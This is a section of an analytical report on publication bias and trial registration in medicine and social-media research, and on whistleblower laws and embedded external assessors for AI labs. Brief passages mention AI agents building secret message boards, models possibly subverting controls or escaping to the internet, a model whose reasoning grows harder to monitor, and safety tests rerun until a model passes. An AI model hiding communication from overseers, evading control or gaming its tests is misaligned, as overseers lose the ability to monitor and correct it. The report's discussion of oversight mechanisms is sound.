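In the published papers, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the files.

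Companies and authors published 97% of the favourable trials and 39% of the unfavourable ones, so an unfavourable trial was about 0.4 times as likely to be published. The five invented gates at the start of this report gave almost the same ratio, 0.42. The real case is worse, though, because 11 of the 14 published unfavourable trials read like successes.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 depression trials, including Turner's 74. The FDA considered 52 of the 105 negative or questionable. Of these 52, 27 went unpublished. Another ten appeared positive in print because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one, and five more had a summary that called the treatment effective. A busy reader would have recognised only the remaining ten as failures.

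Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, looked at 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's view, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published papers still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but by half as much as before.

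### Trial registration

Trial registration is one likely reason for the improvement. Before they have results, researchers describe the trial's purpose, design and primary outcome (the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked) in a public database. Outsiders can then see whether a trial has gone unpublished or its paper has changed the primary outcome. A 1997 US law led to one such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and from 2005 leading journals refused to publish new trials that were unregistered.

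Of the 30 newer trials that Turner and colleagues list, six were never published in a journal, and the list gives no registry number for any of those six. Every trial with a number was published in a journal, although one paper presented two failed trials as successful. This fits the idea that registration makes trials harder to suppress. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so the pattern may reflect the choices of very few companies.

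In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

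Few large trials of this kind go unpublished, so missing studies can't explain much of the difference. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" benefit by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main result.

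The comparison doesn't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every trial on one side of the year 2000 was registered and every trial on the other side wasn't, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible:

- Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help.
- NHLBI staff became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials.
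- Journals began to demand fuller reports of what happened to every participant.

Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, some as early as 1991. The database can't have influenced how researchers first designed those 18, although it could still have limited how they reported them.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. About as many trials compared the treatment with a placebo after 2000 as before, so the later treatments weren't held to a harder comparison. Drug companies hadn't withdrawn either, since they helped with money or medicines in 23 of the 25 later trials. The earlier trials more often measured things that are easier to change than death rates, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. But among the earlier trials that counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks, about half still showed a benefit. Registration remains a plausible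 explanation for the fall, but 55 trials from one agency can't show how much of it registration explains.

### Why silence becomes suspicious

A model from accounting research helps explain why registration should work even if nobody forces a company to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. An unfavourable comparison is close to such a fact if competitors learn nothing from it and it doesn't reduce the company's sales.

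In a simple version, a product's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. With probability p, the company has evidence that shows the exact quality. It can publish the evidence or stay silent, but it can't fake it. A company without evidence can't prove that it has none. If a company publishes, buyers value the product at its true quality. Otherwise they value it at x, the average quality of all silent companies' products.

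1. A company with evidence publishes if its quality is above x and stays silent if it is below x, because silence is then worth more than the truth.
2. Some silent companies have no evidence. They make up a share 1 − p of all companies, and their average quality is 1/2.
3. Other silent companies are hiding evidence of a quality below x. They make up a share p·x of all companies, and their average quality is x/2.
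4. The average over both groups is [(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x], and this must equal x.
5. Multiplying out gives p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the company has evidence (p) | It withholds anything below (x) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |

To check the first row, take 1,000 companies. About 500 have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 207 are hiding evidence, and their average quality is about 0.207. The average for all 707 is 0.41, which is the threshold.

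Companies with bad results benefit when buyers mistake them for companies with no results. As p approaches 1, almost every company has results, so buyers treat silence as bad news. Even a company with a poor product then does better by publishing than by letting buyers assume something worse. Registering a study has the same effect for that study, because outsiders know that somebody ran it. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye later modeled investors who sometimes learn whether a company has information, and found that companies withheld less as investors became more likely to learn this.

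The model's result depends on outsiders paying attention and drawing the right conclusion. Few patients look up missing trials, so real companies can get away with more silence than the formula implies. The model also treats p as fixed, but a company that fears the answer can choose not to run the study, and registration doesn't prevent that.

### The 2020 election studies

Meta and academics combined advance registration with strong contract terms when they studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) calls the project the first of its kind by any technology company.

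*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contract barred Meta from blocking any result and gave the lead academic authors the final say over the analysis and the text. The team also registered its analysis plan before the data were available. A Meta employee whose slides go through legal review has no such rights.

The academics also let an outsider, University of Wisconsin-Madison professor Michael Wagner, observe the partnership. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and did 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and staff of the academic team. He described the arrangements in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

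| Part of the project | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Money | Meta paid for the studies, and the academics took no pay |
| Experiments | The academics designed them, but Meta ruled out inventing new features and could refuse on privacy or legal grounds |
| Raw data on users | Meta kept them, while the academics checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen |
| Order of the papers | Both sides agreed on it, following Meta's suggestions |
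| Analysis and text | The lead academic authors |

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran for three months around the election with 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook showed half of them fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics, which cut the share of such posts from 53.7% to 36.2%. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the team had listed in advance, including hostility to the other party.

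Of two other experiments, one replaced Facebook's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed and the other removed reshared posts. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that neither significantly affected polarisation. The fourth paper, which was less comfortable for Meta, found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw largely separate political news, and that ranking and sharing increased the separation.

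Wagner concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the partnership was "independence by permission" and shouldn't be a model for future ones. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew. For one paper, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

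Meta's researchers had also told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and Meta recommended finishing the papers on those experiments first. Experiments are quicker to analyse, which is an innocent reason for that order. But when the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation, at least 13 papers were still unfinished.

The contract didn't cover what Meta said about the results. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone don't cause harmful polarisation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, several of the academics thought Meta was overstating the findings, as did Wagner and the journal *Science*. Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to the headline on its coverage, "Wired to Split", but the journal refused.

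### The algorithm changes

A more serious dispute followed over the experiment that compared the time-ordered feed with Facebook's normal algorithm. The experiment found 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources under the algorithm, which seemed to reflect well on the algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce misinformation. These changes altered the algorithm in the middle of the experiment, and the experiment's published paper didn't mention them.

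Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period of the changes. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the time-ordered feed, the algorithm showed about 59. By a rough calculation, it would have shown about 78 without the 24% drop (59/0.76), and its advantage would shrink from 41% to 22%.

This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. If election misinformation was surging at the time, the changes may have had an effect larger than 24%. The original paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results, but readers couldn't know that the algorithm had changed.

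Meta had good reason to fight misinformation after a tense election, and there is no evidence that it made the changes to influence the study. The New York Times had reported on some of them. However, the study plan bound the academics but not Meta's engineers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to putting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

### What would transfer to AI labs

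A large drug trial takes years, costs millions and tests one main question. AI researchers can run a test in an afternoon, reword the questions and run it again. Much of their work is exploratory, so they don't yet know what they are looking for. Requiring them to register every experiment would waste their time and produce more entries than outsiders could check. If a lab registered 10,000 experiments a year, hardly anyone would notice that 50 embarrassing results were missing.

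Registration is also easier to evade when experiments are quick to run. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies can try out study designs in private before they announce one. For example, a lab could test a model for dangerous medical advice with 20 sets of questions and find failure rates from 2% to 7%. It could then register the set that gave 2%, run it again and truthfully report that it had followed its plan. Registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the outcome, have the same weakness because the company may already know the outcome.

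Registration would suit a smaller group of studies: those that a lab intends to rely on when it releases a model or makes a public claim, and planned studies of how products affect users. Researchers usually design these in advance. The lab could register the test, the model version and the result that would count as a failure. If an entry would reveal a secret, the lab could file it confidentially with a regulator. A register would have exposed the disappearance of a study like Project Mercury, the Facebook study that Meta stopped in 2020.

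A register also needs somebody who can check it for gaps. Turner's team could count the missing trials because the FDA already had the results. No public body appears to hold a complete set of any AI lab's test results. But AI labs, unlike hospitals, can have computers record every run automatically. An inspector with access to those records could see whether a lab had run 20 versions of a test before registering one.

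AI labs could easily copy the terms of the election studies by promising outside researchers that they control the text and that the lab won't block results. OpenAI's published terms for outside economists offered less than this. The break-glass dispute suggests that labs should also have to report any change to the product during the study. This matters even more for chatbots because companies update them often, so a study may begin on one model and end on another.

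In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) point out that scientists can study a drug or a food without the manufacturer's help, but can't study a social media feed without the platform's help. AI models fall in between, because anyone can test a public chatbot but only the lab has the usage data and unreleased models.

Registration can't help with a finding that nobody planned to look for. OpenAI's researchers didn't set out to discover that their agents were building secret message boards, and Olivieri didn't begin her trials to show that the drug was failing. She had her result and knew which patients needed to hear it, but she lacked a contract that let her tell them.

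## Protected channels for AI researchers

A protected research channel lets a finding reach decision-makers, regulators or the public without the consent of the managers it embarrasses. Nancy Olivieri had no such channel, but AI researchers now have several, most of them created since 2024. They differ in who may use them, which findings they cover, who receives those findings and who can block them.

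### The labs' own promises

The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to adopt four principles. Two, on non-disparagement agreements and retaliation, dealt with punishment for speaking. Under the other two, companies would set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would also let current and former staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets were protected. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

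The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first and share confidential information publicly only if it failed. They didn't define failure, so a researcher who has waited three months for an answer may think the process has failed while the company thinks it is still investigating.

Some labs have since published policies for raising concerns. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, released in October 2024, includes an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation against people who report in good faith. Under Anthropic's 2024 rules for severe risks, staff can anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the rules. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative began pressing labs in 2025 to publish their policies, it said only OpenAI had done so.

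Any employee can normally use an internal reporting policy to raise almost any subject, but the finding goes to the company, which can keep it from going further. The policy works when a middle manager is hiding something that executives would want to know, but much less well when the executives already know. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, for example, had no trouble reaching executives.

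### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, gives some of these promises legal force. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

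The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whom the law defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team. Courts may have to decide. Contractors, who do much of the testing at some labs, are not covered.

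AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the developer has broken the transparency rules in SB 53

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

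Under these conditions, LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths seems not to qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may not either. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't qualify, however large. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

The second ground is broad. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. A researcher whose test results contradict the company's public account could therefore report the false account, even if they can't show that a disaster is likely. LawAI thinks any employee could do this, because California's older whistleblower law, which Satrajit Chatterjee used against Google, protects employees in general when they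 report illegal conduct.

A covered employee may take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, an outside evaluator, would probably not be protected, whatever he told them. Mikita Balesni's conversations with OpenAI's board members are more likely to be protected, but only if he was telling them about a danger or violation that the law covers.

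Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, so a research manager can't lawfully keep a report from the board. This requirement doesn't apply to an officer or director accused in the report.

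LawAI found that staff may use this channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A researcher with only an early, worrying result could report it, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Early results are often all anyone has when a lab could most easily change course.

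SB 53's rules of proof help employees considerably. Leopold Aschenbrenner was fired before the law passed, but his dispute with OpenAI over whether his security memo contributed to the firing shows how the rules would work. If a court accepted that SB 53 covered the memo, he would only have to show that it more likely than not contributed to his firing. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, for instance because he had sent a document to outsiders.

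Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider how their decision would affect other employees' willingness to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to a company than a fine from the state labor commissioner. LawAI reports that the fine is at most $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower rules, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

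The effect of a report is less clear. The attorney general may pass it to lawmakers or other agencies but, according to LawAI, has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of them. The public will therefore learn roughly what employees reported, but perhaps not which lab it concerned.

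### European law and a bill in Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

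The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and relatives who might face retaliation at work. People can report to the company or directly to an authority. They can also go to the press if nobody takes appropriate action in time, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A company therefore has less power to suppress a finding by ignoring it.

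The directive's main limit is that it protects people who report a danger only if they have reasonable grounds to think it involves a breach of one of the listed laws, while SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law. The directive may also be of little use to a researcher who lives in San Francisco and has an American employment contract, even if the lab sells its models in Europe. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU, but a British law from 1998 protects some disclosures about dangers to health and safety.

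US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of victims. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, where remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. An employment contract could not waive these rights.

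Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Until it does, a lab researcher whose contract is under another state's law can't rely on SB 53. The researcher depends instead on that state's rules and on older federal laws about particular subjects, such as fraud against investors.

### Assessors inside the labs

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab, with access to internal systems and agreed rights to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of such assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

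Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun this work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

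The first large result came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

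Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its readers therefore know that they can't check its estimate, while readers of Google's edited papers in 2020 had no such warning.

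The assessment also revealed that Anthropic had described an internal finding differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with what METR disclosed about the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

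The public sentence was accurate by the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below 2. The number mattered because Anthropic watches the pace of its research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would not have learned of this disagreement from Anthropic's report alone.

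OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the main published terms, with METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Assessor | Work | What the lab can hold back | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Non-public information | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and how they affect its findings |
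| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models try to subvert controls | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report |
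| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | Confidential information | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Confidential information | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more material, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

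The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because labs often use their strongest systems themselves before releasing them. The model that reached the internet in September was a research model. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the finding would go to the board committee but not to the public, at least until the model was released.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is ordinary responsible disclosure when the problem is a security flaw. But publishing a finding that a safety test is badly designed gives attackers nothing to exploit, so a delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

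Employees cannot easily use these assessors to pass on a concern. OpenAI approves in advance which staff may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. For example, if an engineer said that colleagues had rerun a safety test until the model passed, Apollo couldn't publish that without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as records of the earlier runs.

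The confirmation rule keeps gossip out of published reports, which is a fair request. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend so soon after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who says it was over how he communicated with METR. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

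### Auditors under the White House accord

Both labs also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, in which the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

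The accord could bring auditors into companies such as Meta that have said little about embedded assessors. But its commitments are voluntary, and the companies will hire their auditors before the standards are ready. These auditors can tell the public only what their contracts allow. The accord will therefore help with unwelcome findings mainly if the January standards specify what auditors may see and publish, and whether staff may approach them in confidence.

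### Rules for reviewing papers

The whistleblower laws deal with dangers and violations, but most of the disputes at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI were about whether an employee could publish a paper. Proposals to change publication review itself are more relevant to those disputes. Nobody seems to have proposed these changes together, and most haven't been tried on papers by a lab's own staff.

- *Written reasons*: the company records why it refused or changed a paper, and who decided. Timnit Gebru asked Google for roughly this in December 2020, and Google refused.
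- *A time limit*: a paper is free to appear if reviewers haven't objected by a fixed date. Outside researchers sometimes have such terms, like the thirty-day review in the contract that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reproduces.
- *An appeal outside the product line*: authors can take a refusal to people who don't answer to the managers it embarrasses. The committee that rejected Chatterjee's chip-design paper would not have qualified.
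- *Registration of evaluations*: the lab records a planned safety test before running it, as medical researchers do with trials.
- *A contractual right to publish*: staff may publish a finding once the company has removed secrets and dangerous details. The academics in Meta's 2020 election studies had a right like this. Nicholas Carlini received special assurances from Anthropic, but a star researcher can negotiate for terms that a new graduate can't.

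Some Google employees wanted to enforce reform from outside. In March 2021 the group Google Walkout for Real Change asked academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited. The memorisation paper would have been refused even though its main result deserved publication, which would have punished researchers who had fought the edits. Requiring authors to disclose such edits would do less damage.

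OpenAI's September 2026 process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models already includes something close to an appeal to the Safety Advisory Group. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. OpenAI could extend the same right to an economist whose paper it had refused.

Written reasons would do the most to reveal a bias like the one in the five-gate example. Suppose an inspector reads one gate's log and finds that reviewers refused 3 of 50 favourable papers and 10 of 50 unfavourable ones. If reviewers treated both kinds alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The inspector would want a second year's log before accusing anyone, but couldn't compare the refusals at all without a log.

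A log can't record the paper a researcher decided not to write, and reviewers who know an inspector will read their reasons may cite "insufficient rigour" whatever their real reason. A right of appeal would help with the second problem, because someone would have to defend the stated reason to a scientist who could check it.

### Three findings, tested

The table applies each channel to three hypothetical findings by a researcher at a Californian lab. In the first, a language model gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect. In the second, the lab's economists forecast that its next product will eliminate a fifth of junior office jobs. In the third, tests suggest that a model could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon.

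| Channel | Biased model | Job-loss forecast | Weapon risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Usually, but the company decides what happens | Usually, but the company decides what happens | Usually, but the company decides what happens |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, for covered employees |
| California's general whistleblower law | Only if someone has broken a law | Only if someone has broken a law | Only if someone has broken a law |
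| EU directive, if it covers the researcher | Only if there is a breach of a listed EU law | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the lab has neglected its duties under the AI Act |
| US federal bill, if passed | Only if there is a breach of federal law or a specific danger to the public | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Current embedded assessors | Outside the main published topics | Outside the main published topics | Possibly, depending on the agreed questions |
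| Contractual right to publish | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the dangerous details |

Whether the law protects someone who reports the biased model depends mostly on how customers use it. If the model only writes poor replies to some people, there may be no violation to report. If an employer uses it to screen job applicants and it marks down those who write in the dialect, the result may break discrimination law. Gebru's paper surveyed risks in a whole class of models, so none of these laws would have given her a right to publish it.

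The job-loss forecast has the least protection. Selling a product that replaces workers is legal, and the harm is not the kind of safety risk that the laws describe. A lawyer might try one exception. If the lab had told investors that it expected no such losses, the forecast could be evidence of fraud, and an employee could take it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chatterjee tried a similar route with Google's chip-design claims. An economist who only wants the public to see the numbers needs a right to publish them or a manager's approval.

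Several channels work for the weapon result, and public release may be the worst of them because the evidence could help an attacker. But even research on severe risks can fall outside SB 53. OpenAI found that better pretraining makes models' reasoning harder to monitor. This weakens a safeguard, but it would be difficult to call it a "specific and substantial danger" from one model. A researcher whose lab refused to release such a paper would probably have no more legal help than the economist.

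### Objections

Companies worry that secrets will leak through these channels. To reduce that risk, SB 53 limits who may receive a report, exempts reports from public-records requests, and requires the attorney general to weigh trade secrets and security before sharing anything. A contractual right to publish is riskier because a careless author could include something harmful, so the company would still need to review papers for secrets. The dispute would then be about the grounds for removing material and who hears appeals.

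Embedded assessors are additional people who could leak secrets or be hacked, but the added risk is small if the lab is already large. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees who know a dangerous secret, adding six equally risky assessors would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.5%. Assessors with access to the lab's most sensitive systems would each be a bigger risk than an average employee, so Anthropic's practice of supplying company equipment is sensible.

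Another objection is that employees will make frivolous claims, perhaps to protect themselves when they expect to lose their jobs. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, which excludes baseless claims, and a court's temporary order can't stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. But defending a case still costs money, and the standard of proof for employers is demanding enough that a company with a fairly good reason for a dismissal could lose. There are no public figures yet on how often this happens. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

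The objection to assessors is that they may become too close to the labs to criticise them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

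Financial ties are the easiest part of this to fix. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it used free access to the company's models, and Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI. Goodfire's position is more awkward because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer. Companies will presumably pay the auditors they hire under the White House accord.

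METR's published work is the best reply to Gyges. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. An assessor captured by the company could have used that agreement as an easy excuse to leave out the criticism.

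That reply doesn't address Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. An assessor who expects to need access next year has a reason to soften this year's report, a pressure METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face investigation. A law could fix this by giving assessors a right of access, as bank supervisors have. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't even protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a problem she considers more basic, which would remain even if assessors had no ties and a legal right of access. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that standards don't rest on assessors' opaque judgement. METR's work at Anthropic supports her argument.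 METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't propose better ones for evidence they aren't allowed to see.
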